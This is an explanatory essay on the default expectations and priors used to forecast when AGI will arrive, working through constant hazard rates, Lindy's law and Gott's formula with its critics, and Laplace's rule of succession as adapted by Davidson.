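# Default expectations for AI timelines when research obstacles cannot be foreseen

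## What a default expectation is, and why AI forecasts need one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Nobody can list every problem researchers still have to solve to build it, or say how long each will take. Every forecaster therefore has to supplement the evidence with a default expectation, which is the forecast they would make without specific evidence about what lies ahead. Two people can accept the same facts about AI in December 2026 and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because their default expectations differ.

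For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, together in November. They agreed on more than he had expected. Their main dispute was over a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems on the same stock of chips, and so speed up their own improvement. Kokotajlo put the chance of extreme superintelligence within the next few years at more than 50%. Erdil gave the loop a 10 to 20% chance over three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil argued that the existing evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in the loop. Kokotajlo expects the known shortcomings of current systems, such as their inefficient use of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI takes over the research. Neither can observe that research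 yet, so each has to rely on a default expectation about how it will go.

The gap between forecasts can be much wider. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint essay by the *AI 2027* team and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. The two groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They all thought that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, and that AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario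 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the same pattern among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

Those data have changed quickly. By November 2026 an OpenAI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) takes both as signs that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best humans. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and reports that most forecasters had expected less. AI has done worse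 at work without clear instructions or quick feedback. In July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin described an AI-managed café in Stockholm that opened with $18,000 and had $2,000 left two months later (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

### The vocabulary of timelines

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is 2034, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. A small chance of a very late arrival can make the mean many years later but hardly moves the median, and if there is any chance that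 AGI never arrives, the mean has no finite value. This is why forecasters mostly quote medians.

Even a median needs its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for a demanding kind of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the experts gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert assigned 80%. If one multiplies the figures through, the chance of AGI by 2050 comes to about 40%, and the date at which it reaches one half moves to the later 2050s. (This is only approximate, since the medians of a panel's answers do not combine exactly.)

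The definition of the target matters as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to how the survey framed the question, so it is not evidence that researchers disagree about hidden obstacles.

A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a given piece of evidence. One common way to choose a prior is to pick a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge a new one. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says that a startup will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of startups, and nearly all end up nothing like Google, so the prior is very low and the founder has to show what makes this one different.

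The choice of reference class is less obvious for AI, and it can decide the result. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and that record makes an AI-driven explosion in growth look very unlikely. But over all of economic history, growth has mostly accelerated, and Karnofsky cites a projection from this longer record that puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He uses the projection to counter the feeling that such a change is too wild to consider, and warns against relying on it as a forecast.

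### What a yearly chance implies

A default often takes the form of a hazard rate: the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest case is a rate that never changes. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, the chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Setting this equal to one half gives the median wait:

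*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

The mean wait is 1/*h*. The table applies these formulas to three rates, counting from December 2026.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | Median date | Mean wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years | 2061 | 50 years | 18% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 2040 | 20 years | 40% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 2033 | 10 years | 65% |

Yearly chances of 2% and 10% both sound low, and a person with no direct evidence might struggle to say which is closer to the truth. But a 2% chance puts the median beyond the working life of many people now in the field, while a 10% chance puts it in 2033. The middle row gives the same year as Erdil's median for full automation.

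Waiting is also a slow way to tell which rate is right. A year without AGI has a probability of 98% under the lowest rate and 90% under the highest, so each such year favours the lowest rate only slightly. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely would, after ten years without AGI, give the lowest a probability of about 70%.

A constant rate is a simplification, because the yearly chance presumably depends on the researchers, money and computing power devoted to AI, all of which have increased. A model could let the rate change over time, but someone would still have to choose its starting value and its path.

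### Three kinds of obstacle

Forecasters need a default less for obstacles that are known and measured, such as limits on the supply of chips and electric power. After coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming projects on their own) took off in December 2025, demand for computing exceeded supply, and by July 2026 the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50%. Wiblin notes that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The AI industry has grown faster than that partly by taking chips and memory away from phones, games and other computers, and by 2030 there will be much less left to take. A forecaster can put a limit like this into a model, with a date and a size, but how far progress depends on computing power remains uncertain.

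Other obstacles are known but not understood. People get better at a job by doing it, and current AI systems do this poorly. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 influential people in the industry believed AI would not do significant jobs until it had continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, or there was some other major advance. Two months later agents were completing substantial software projects alone, although as far as Wiblin could tell nobody had made any progress on continual learning. Patel (2026) still argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the models' missing learning abilities limit their productivity. Researchers can name the gap, but they were wrong about what it would prevent, and they may be wrong again about which jobs depend on closing it.

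Some obstacles are unforeseen in the full sense, meaning that they will delay progress but nobody can now describe them. Any example therefore has to come from the past. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that trains a neural network by passing an error signal backwards through its layers. Five years later Sepp Hochreiter showed that this signal tends to shrink or grow exponentially on the way back, so that the layers furthest from the output may learn almost nothing. This "vanishing gradient" was one reason, along with slow computers and scarce data, why networks with many layers remained hard to train for years. A forecaster in 1986 would hardly have foreseen it. The list of landmark discoveries in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* has no entry between the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in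 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010.

An allowance for obstacles of this last kind can only come from a default, and it can be large. In the timeline quoted above, Astral Codex Ten gives mostly specific reasons for a somewhat late AGI, including a shortage of computing power and the lack of a proper memory. It puts a quarter of the probability after 2045, and the leading reason it gives for those dates is "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". Alexander could not determine from measurements of chips or benchmarks whether that quarter should be a tenth or a half.

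### Three questions that share a name

People also use the word "default" for three different questions, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

Whether the present trend will continue and whether AGI will arrive by a given date are separate questions. On the first, Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. On the second, Karnofsky considered AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and in 2021 he estimated the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. A third question, which side must supply the argument, is about how to conduct the debate rather than about the future of AI.

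In their joint essay in Asterisk, both groups expected scores on existing benchmarks to keep rising until they reached the top. Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that AGI was near, because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real jobs. One can therefore accept that a trend will continue and still expect AGI to take decades, unless something links a given score to the ability to do the work. The present trend could also flatten, and a new method could still produce AGI soon afterwards.

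The burden of proof is the duty to supply the argument, and it falls on whoever departs from the default. In a criminal trial the law assigns it to the prosecution, but forecasting has no such law, so each camp can assign it to the other. Astral Codex Ten places it on those who say that the trend will stop short of some alarming level. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the picture of AI as a normal technology correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which in effect places the burden on people who expect one.

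Begging the question means using a conclusion as a premise in the argument for it. Someone begs the question if they argue that AGI is far off because many hidden obstacles remain, but believe in those obstacles only because AGI seems far off. The same is true of someone who argues that AGI is near because nothing will interrupt the trend, but trusts the trend only because AGI seems near.

Forecasters have proposed several rules meant to supply a default without this circularity. Lindy's law uses the age of a trend, and Laplace's rule of succession uses the record of attempts that have not yet succeeded. Another approach extends the curve of past progress through any future obstacles, because earlier progress met obstacles too. People who expect AGI later often reply that research keeps uncovering difficulties nobody had listed, and that a forecast should allow for more of them. Some modellers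 try to quantify that allowance by adding a term for unknown delays, while others spread their probability over a very wide range of dates.

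## Expecting a trend to last as long again as it has lasted

The simplest default forecast for a trend uses only its age. Scott Alexander argued for it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a reply to people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. He grants that all growth ends. An epidemic slows once most people have caught the disease. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when ramjets reached their limit and nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. But people can know that growth will end without knowing when, and Alexander lists several forecasters who predicted a flattening that did not come.

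Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. In AI, forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but they are less sure how long researchers can keep finding new kinds of training data. Nobody can fully explain why scaling laws hold (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data). He argues that anyone who distrusts the detailed forecasts should fall back on Lindy's law. He counts the "scaling era" from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Under the law, it should last roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

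He supports the rule with a story about geysers. You walk past a geyser, knowing nothing about geysers, and read on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. The formula behind Alexander's 22% matches these intuitions, giving the first geyser a chance of about one in 900 million and the second 86%. Monton and Kierland had used a similar story in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), about one geyser that has been spouting for ten minutes and another for ten years. Most people would be far more surprised to see the second one stop in front of them.

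### A random moment in the life of a trend

The formula comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who thought of it while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes Gott's account in a critique of the method, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle two quarters of the Wall's existence. If he was there at the start of that period, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and if he was there at the end, a third as long. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of coming down between two years eight months and 24 years after his visit. It came down 20 years after his visit, and he published the method in 1993.

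For a trend of age *a* and unknown total duration *T*, Gott's assumption is that the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *t* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has exactly that probability of falling below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so:

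P(at least *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more, and so a 2/9 chance (22%) of ending within two years.

Under this formula, the chance that a trend ends in the coming year is 1/(*a* + 1), which falls as the trend ages, from 12.5% at age seven to 6.7% at age 14. For a seven-year-old trend, a constant yearly chance of 11.8% gives the same 22% chance of ending within two years, but only a 3% chance of lasting another 28 years, compared with 20% under Gott's formula.

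Gott has tested the rule on real cases, using the range that should be right 95% of the time, which puts the remaining time between 1/39 and 39 times the present age. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports on 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Forty had closed, all within the range. The range was right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power that day and wrong for 17, with one still undecided.

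These results are weaker evidence than they look. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023), a mathematical study by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that estimates of this kind are too low as often as they are too high, whatever the true lifespans are. If someone guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person would live as long again as they had lived so far, half the guesses would be too low and half too high, even though a five-year-old will almost certainly live past ten and a 90-year-old will not reach 180. The guesses would be well calibrated as a group, but most would be very wrong. The rule can therefore score well across hundreds of leaders and still be a poor guide to any particular leader, and Alexander applies it to one particular trend.

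### Ignorance about the total duration

The same formula follows from a prior over how long trends last. Someone who has no idea of the right scale might treat every order of magnitude alike, so that a total duration of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to 100 years. This makes the prior density proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the total duration in years. The chance of observing the trend at around age *a* is also proportional to 1/*T*, if the observation is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. Multiplying the two gives 1/*T*². Durations shorter than *a* are ruled out, and scaling the rest to a total probability of one gives a density of *a*/*T*². The probability that the trend lasts at least *t* more years is then *a*/(*a* + *t*), as before.

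Monton and Kierland think the best argument for this prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. This prior is the only one that gives numerically the same predictions whatever the time of the visit and whether the clock beside the geyser counts minutes or years. Its probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1, which some statisticians find unacceptable, but the forecast it produces is an ordinary probability distribution.

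Ord gives another derivation, and it perhaps fits AI better. Suppose the trend has a constant hazard rate *k*, but nobody knows what it is, and every value from zero up to some maximum *K* seems equally likely. Averaging the survival curves for all these rates gives

P(still going at age *t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*)

which is close to 1/(*Kt*) once *Kt* is large. Dividing the value at age *a* + *t* by the value at age *a* gives *a*/(*a* + *t*) again. The trend does not get any sturdier in this version. Each year that it survives is evidence against the higher rates, so an observer's estimate of the danger falls while the danger itself stays the same.

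This derivation also shows that the rule works only if the hazard rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the yearly risk is always at least 5%, the expected remaining life eventually stops growing with age. Ord finds that the effect persists even when the hazard increases as a power of age, but disappears when it increases exponentially, as it does for people in later life. The AI trend has depended on rapidly growing amounts of money, chips and electricity, so it is at least plausible that its hazard is rising quickly too.

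### "On average" and the median

Alexander states the law in two ways. A process will continue "on average" about as long as it already has, and the median prediction for the time to the next change is the time since the last one. Only the second statement is true under Gott's formula. The median remaining life equals the age *a*, because the chance of lasting another *a* years is *a*/(*a* + *a*), or one half. The mean remaining life is infinite. For a seven-year-old trend, it is 19 years if one counts no more than 100 years ahead, 35 years if one counts up to 1,000, and 51 years if one counts up to 10,000, and each further tenfold extension adds another 16 years.

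It is possible to build a version in which the mean equals the age, but it needs a different survival formula:

P(at least *t* more years) = (*a* / (*a* + *t*))²

For a seven-year-old trend, this gives a chance of (7/9)², or about 60%, of lasting two more years, so the chance that it ends within two years rises from 22% to about 40%. The median remaining life falls to 2.9 years. Someone who took "on average, another seven years" literally would therefore think the trend more likely than not to end by the spring of 2029, whereas under Gott's formula the chance reaches 50% only in 2033.

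Both formulas are Pareto distributions, a family in which long durations become rarer as a power of their length. Ord proves that the mean and the median remaining duration cannot both always equal the age, and he notes that people who invoke the law differ over which one they use. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the law in 1982, stated it in terms of the mean. Gott's derivations support the median version. Alexander's 22% also uses the median, so his "on average" is best read loosely, not as the mean. He also admits that he does not know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI.

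### When the trend began

The formula uses the trend's age, which depends on what one counts as the trend. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a 2024 forum post, opens by pointing out that people have to define a thing before they can apply the rule to it. Alexander calls the usual starting date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, which would give 18% instead of 22%. Other starting points change the answer much more. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024.

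| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Median end | Lasts at least 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 | 74% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 | 58% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2028 | 29% |

With the formula that makes the mean equal the age, the chances of an end within two years would be 23%, 40% and 75%.

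A forecaster who believes that the present trend would reach AGI in five more years can take the chance of it lasting that long from the last column. Under Lindy's law, that chance is nearly three in four if the trend began with deep learning and less than one in three if it began with reasoning models. All three start dates refer to real events, and the law provides no way to choose between them.

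Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, but forecasters can disagree about when that was. Someone who thinks reasoning models continued the earlier trend by other means will count from 2019 or before, while someone who thinks they replaced a method that was running out will count from 2024 and has to conclude that the current method could easily stop working soon. The right starting date therefore depends on what drives AI progress, which the rule was supposed to let forecasters ignore.

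The present trend could also end because progress speeds up, which Alexander mentions might happen if AI begins to improve itself. The 22% therefore covers both slowdowns and speed-ups, and the chance of a slowdown within two years is 22% minus the chance of a speed-up. The age of the trend gives no basis for estimating how the 22% divides between the two.

### Whether people notice trends at random

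Gott's derivation requires that the moment of observation not depend on the trend's age. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. Monton and Kierland make the same point with a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start and leaves some minutes later, while it is still spouting. The visitors learn nothing about whether geysers run for an hour or for years, since they would have seen the same thing either way. If the bus had instead happened to pass a geyser that had been spouting for that long, they would have had some evidence for the shorter duration, because a geyser seen by chance is more likely to be young if geysers do not last long.

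People don't encounter the AI trend at a random time either. Most began to ask how long it would last only after it had become striking. Gott's version partly accounts for this, because he counts only the period during which people can observe something, which may be shorter than its whole existence. If the public could notice the trend only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people had been watching it for about three and a half years when Alexander wrote. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/5.5, or 36%.

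Growing attention makes a bigger difference. If the number of people who ask the question doubles every year for as long as the trend lasts, half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the final year, and about three-quarters in the final two. If a person asking today is a random member of that group, the trend has about a 75% chance of ending within two years.

The difficulty is general. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), the philosopher of science John Norton points out that an observer placed at random by one clock is not placed at random by another. A clock could count years, people, or people weighted by how long they live, and Norton considers it virtually impossible to know which clock is right. For AI, a clock could also count the hours researchers have worked or the calculations computers have performed. If the total of all computing ever devoted to AI doubled each year, a clock that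 counted calculations would also give 75%. On that clock, the rule predicts that the trend will last for one more doubling, rather than for as many years as it has already lasted.

### What remains once the age is known

Caves has a more basic objection. He accepts that a random visitor who does not know a process's age has an even chance of arriving in its first half. But he argues that once the visitor learns the age from the sign, the randomness of the visit no longer matters, and the forecast depends entirely on what the visitor already believed about how long such things last.

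Suppose that trends of a certain kind last either exactly ten years or exactly 30, that the two types start equally often, and that you come across one that is seven years old. By Gott's reasoning, it is three times as likely to be the shorter type, because a random moment is three times as likely to land near year seven of a ten-year trend as near year seven of a 30-year trend. That gives a 75% chance that the trend will end in three years. Caves replies that 30-year trends are also three times as likely to be under way at any given moment. The two factors cancel, so the chance remains 50%, and the trend's age only rules out durations below seven years.

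On this analysis, the form of the prediction depends entirely on the prior, and Gott's formula now requires a prior of 1/*T*² instead of 1/*T*. Caves still thinks the formula is the best available guess when one can identify no time scale, past or future, but he thinks this seldom happens.

Monton and Kierland answer both Caves and the physicist Ken Olum, who made the same objection in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002). They reply that a prior can describe the processes that exist now instead of all those that ever start. In the example, if you believed that half of the trends *currently under way* were of the ten-year type, you would already have allowed for long trends being more likely to be observed, and 75% would be correct. Rationality does not require either choice of prior. They add that real information about how you came across a process can undermine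 Caves's cancellation as easily as it undermines Gott's assumption.

Both sides do the arithmetic correctly but disagree about which population the prior describes. For geysers, one could settle this by counting, but nobody has a census of technological trends, finished or current, so for AI the question has no empirical answer at present. The defence also has a weakness. If an appeal to ignorance works for only one of two equally reasonable descriptions of what one doesn't know, then ignorance alone can't justify the 22% figure.

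### Trends with a natural expiry

To challenge Gott's formula with a bet, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department in 1999 and picked the six that were over ten years old. The formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. Caves later checked with the owners and found that all six dogs had died, so he would have won $6,000 (Caves 2008, *Predicting future duration from present age*).

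Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his 95% range should do well on all 24. This is true, but it concedes a lot, because anyone who knows a dog's age and roughly how long dogs live can tell whether the dog is special, and should then stop using the formula. Gott's own analysis of Bill Clinton's presidency is an example of the same point that is more favourable to him. When Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the formula gave him between three and 4,953 more. Allowing for the two-term limit and the fates of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days. He left 2,795 days later. Gott thinks that better data should replace the formula, but that the formula remains useful where there are none.

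Known time scales can also correct the formula when it predicts too long a wait. In 2008, the Chicago Cubs baseball team had not won the World Series since 1908, so the formula gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. Caves thought this absurd, because players, managers and owners all change far more often than that. If each of the 30 major-league teams has an equal chance every year, the chance of another 99 years without a title is only 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Gott's formula had put the chance of a win by then at about 8%, and the equal-chances assumption had put it at 26%.

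The AI trend has its own time scales, notably those set by the supply of advanced chips. If such a limit were certain to end the trend by 2033, Gott's formula for a seven-year-old trend would have to exclude every longer duration. Those durations hold half the probability, so the chance of the trend ending within two years would double from 22% to 44%. With a limit at 2040, it would be 33%. No known limit is that firm, since better algorithms could keep progress going on the same chips. But Alexander's 22% is as low as it is partly because the formula gives weight to possibilities that hardly anyone in the debate believes in, such as the trend continuing unchanged for another 50 years.

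Monton and Kierland concede most of this, saying that the exact formula is seldom appropriate in practice because people nearly always know something about the process. They defend a weaker claim, that things that have lasted longer will often continue for longer, but this claim doesn't give a percentage. For example, a couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than one married for a few weeks, though Gott's numbers would be wrong for both. Even the weaker claim has exceptions, most obviously adult human life, and it is an open question whether AI progress is another.

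They also warn against confusing Gott's argument with a more familiar one, which predicts that something will last because of what sustains it. The pyramids were already very old when ancient writers listed the Seven Wonders, and they have outlasted the others, but their extreme sturdiness explains this better than Gott's rule does. Similarly, someone might trust the AI trend because researchers have repeatedly found ways round a shortage of data. That may be a good reason, but it is evidence about what sustains the trend, and it would still be evidence if nobody knew the trend's age.

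### Whether ignorance supports a probability at all

Alexander recommends Lindy's law "in conditions of true ignorance", but Norton denies that true ignorance can support any such probabilities. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) argues that complete ignorance "is not a probability distribution". The probabilities of an outcome and its opposite must add up to one, so giving a low probability to one gives a high probability to the other. Someone who gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years also gives it a 78% chance of lasting longer, and a person with no evidence either way has no right to such a fairly confident opinion.

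Norton applies this to forecasts from age alone, which seem to him to make a prediction without evidence to support it. They start by assuming only that we are equally likely to observe a process at any moment of its life. Because the probabilities of all those moments must sum to one, each moment gets a smaller share, 1/*T*, when the process is longer, and the forecast follows from that share. In Norton's own system, every interval of future dates gets the same neutral degree of support, even when one interval contains another. Knowing a process's age then gives no reason to prefer one finite interval over another.

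Norton also argues, mistakenly, that any forecast independent of the units of time must be proportional to 1/*T*, and so cannot add up to one. Gott's density, *a*/*T*², also keeps its form when one converts both *a* and *T* from years into days, and it does add up to one. The argument about neutrality does not depend on this claim.

Monton and Kierland had already responded to a similar position from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that anyone without data should collect some. They find this hard to follow in practice, because someone who applied it strictly would be no more surprised to see a geyser stop after millions of years than after a few seconds. Their reply is persuasive for geysers whose ages differ by such large factors, where almost any prior would lead to the same conclusion. It is much less persuasive for AI, where the plausible ages of the trend run from two to 14 years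 and the dispute is over whether the chance of an early end is closer to an eighth or a half.

A forecaster can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single number or none. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, answers Norton by representing ignorance with a family of probability functions. Norton rejects this approach as an attempt to imitate neutrality with the wrong kind of mathematics. A family containing Gott's formula with each of the three start dates gives a chance of between 12.5% and 50% that the AI trend ends within two years. Adding the version in which the mean equals the age raises the upper end of the range to 75%.

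## Starting from the record of attempts that have not yet succeeded

Lindy's law forecasts how long present progress will continue, but not whether that will be long enough to produce AGI. Another rule can be used to estimate directly the chance that the next attempt to build AGI will succeed, based on how many have failed so far. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and general intelligence in machines has been one of the field's central aims ever since. If each year since then counts as one attempt, there have been 70 failures.

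None of the 70 attempts succeeded, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the next has no chance, because a first success often follows a run of failures. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that avoids this mistake, now known as the rule of succession. It gives the chance of success on the next attempt as:

(successes so far + 1) / (attempts so far + 2)

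This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For AGI, the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%.

### Where the formula comes from

Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that someone who knows nothing about *p* should treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *N* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a run of failures makes high values of *p* much less likely. After *N* failures, the probability density for *p* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*N*, and its average is 1/(*N* + 2).

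Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the same result with billiard balls. Someone rolls one ball across a table and marks where it stops, then rolls more balls and counts each one that stops to the left of the mark as a success. The mark's position represents the unknown chance of success. After 70 failures, the first ball is the leftmost of 71. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any of the 72 places relative to the other balls, and only the place at the far left is a success, so the chance of success is 1/72.

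This picture also gives the chance over several attempts. The first ball is the leftmost of *N* + 1 balls with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and the leftmost of *N* + *t* + 1 balls with probability 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives:

P(no success in the next *t* attempts) = (*N* + 1) / (*N* + *t* + 1)

With 70 failures so far, the chance that the next ten years also fail is 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%. The chance reaches 50% after 71 more years, in 2097. It approaches 100% if the attempts continue forever, because the rule assigns zero probability to AGI being impossible.

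### One formula on two clocks

Laplace's rule uses almost the same arithmetic as Gott's formula for Lindy's law, *a*/(*a* + *t*). With an age of 70 years, Gott's formula gives a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12.3% from Laplace's. The two rules seem to favour opposite sides of the debate only because people apply them to different things. Someone can apply the formula to either the progress of AI since 2019 or the absence of AGI since 1956, and each further year of either makes it look more likely to continue.

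The two forecasts can differ widely. For someone who believes that the present trend would reach AGI in five more years, Lindy's law gives a 58% chance that it will do so if the trend began in 2019, while the rule of succession gives a chance below 7%. They differ because the rule of succession uses only the count of past failures and leaves out the belief that the trend leads to AGI.

### How long one attempt lasts

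Treating each year of AI research as one attempt is arbitrary, and the length chosen affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. To estimate the chance of another quiet decade, one treats the past decade as a single attempt and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly attempts and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before any observations, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it only 1/11.

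To repair the rule, Sevilla and Erdil divide time into ever shorter attempts until they merge into a continuous rate. If an event has not happened in *T* years, the chance that it will not happen in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), which is Gott's formula again. The repair now makes little difference for AGI. The chance of AGI within ten years is 11.1% if an attempt lasts ten years, 12.3% if it lasts one year and 12.5% in the continuous version.

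But the repair depends on an added assumption. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior that, like Jaynes's, does not depend on the unit of time. For an event that has never happened, that prior puts so much weight on rates close to zero that the formula predicts the event will never happen. They avoid this absurd result by adding a "virtual success" to the record, as Laplace's rule does. Adding half a success instead would make the ten-year chance of AGI 6.5%, so the record of failures alone does not determine the forecast.

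Sevilla and Erdil also warn that their version is no less aggressive than Laplace's. It works poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

### Why Davidson rejected the plain rule

The most detailed attempt to adapt the rule to AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much effort and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI still does not exist, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what this person should have expected in 2021.

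Laplace's rule of succession, applied without modification, gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts far too high is still too high after the failures have lowered it. The early forecasts also depend heavily on how long each attempt is assumed to last, since the chance of success within the first ten years would have been 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with monthly ones.

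*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes the problem to the assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely. Under this assumption, a chance between 0 and 0.0001 is as plausible as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes succeed only rarely, and it is hard to think of any whose chance of success would fall in the second range. In his summary in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson adds that the plain rule would make the same forecast for building a ladder to the Moon.

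Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster must choose: the chance of success on the first attempt, the number of virtual successes, the date when the attempts began, and the definition of an attempt. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses some general knowledge about research but none about the state of AI.

### The chance of success on the first attempt

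The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. For yearly attempts, Davidson favoured a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. If there is one virtual success, this is equivalent to starting with 299 imaginary failures instead of Laplace's one. The 70 real failures since 1956 bring the total to 369, so the chance of AGI within the next ten years is:

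1 − 369/379 = 2.6%

In 1956, the rule would have put the chance of success within ten years at 3.2%. Seventy years of failure have therefore lowered the forecast by less than a fifth. The forecast is supposed to reflect the record, but the imaginary failures outnumber the real ones by more than four to one, so it depends almost entirely on how Davidson chose them.

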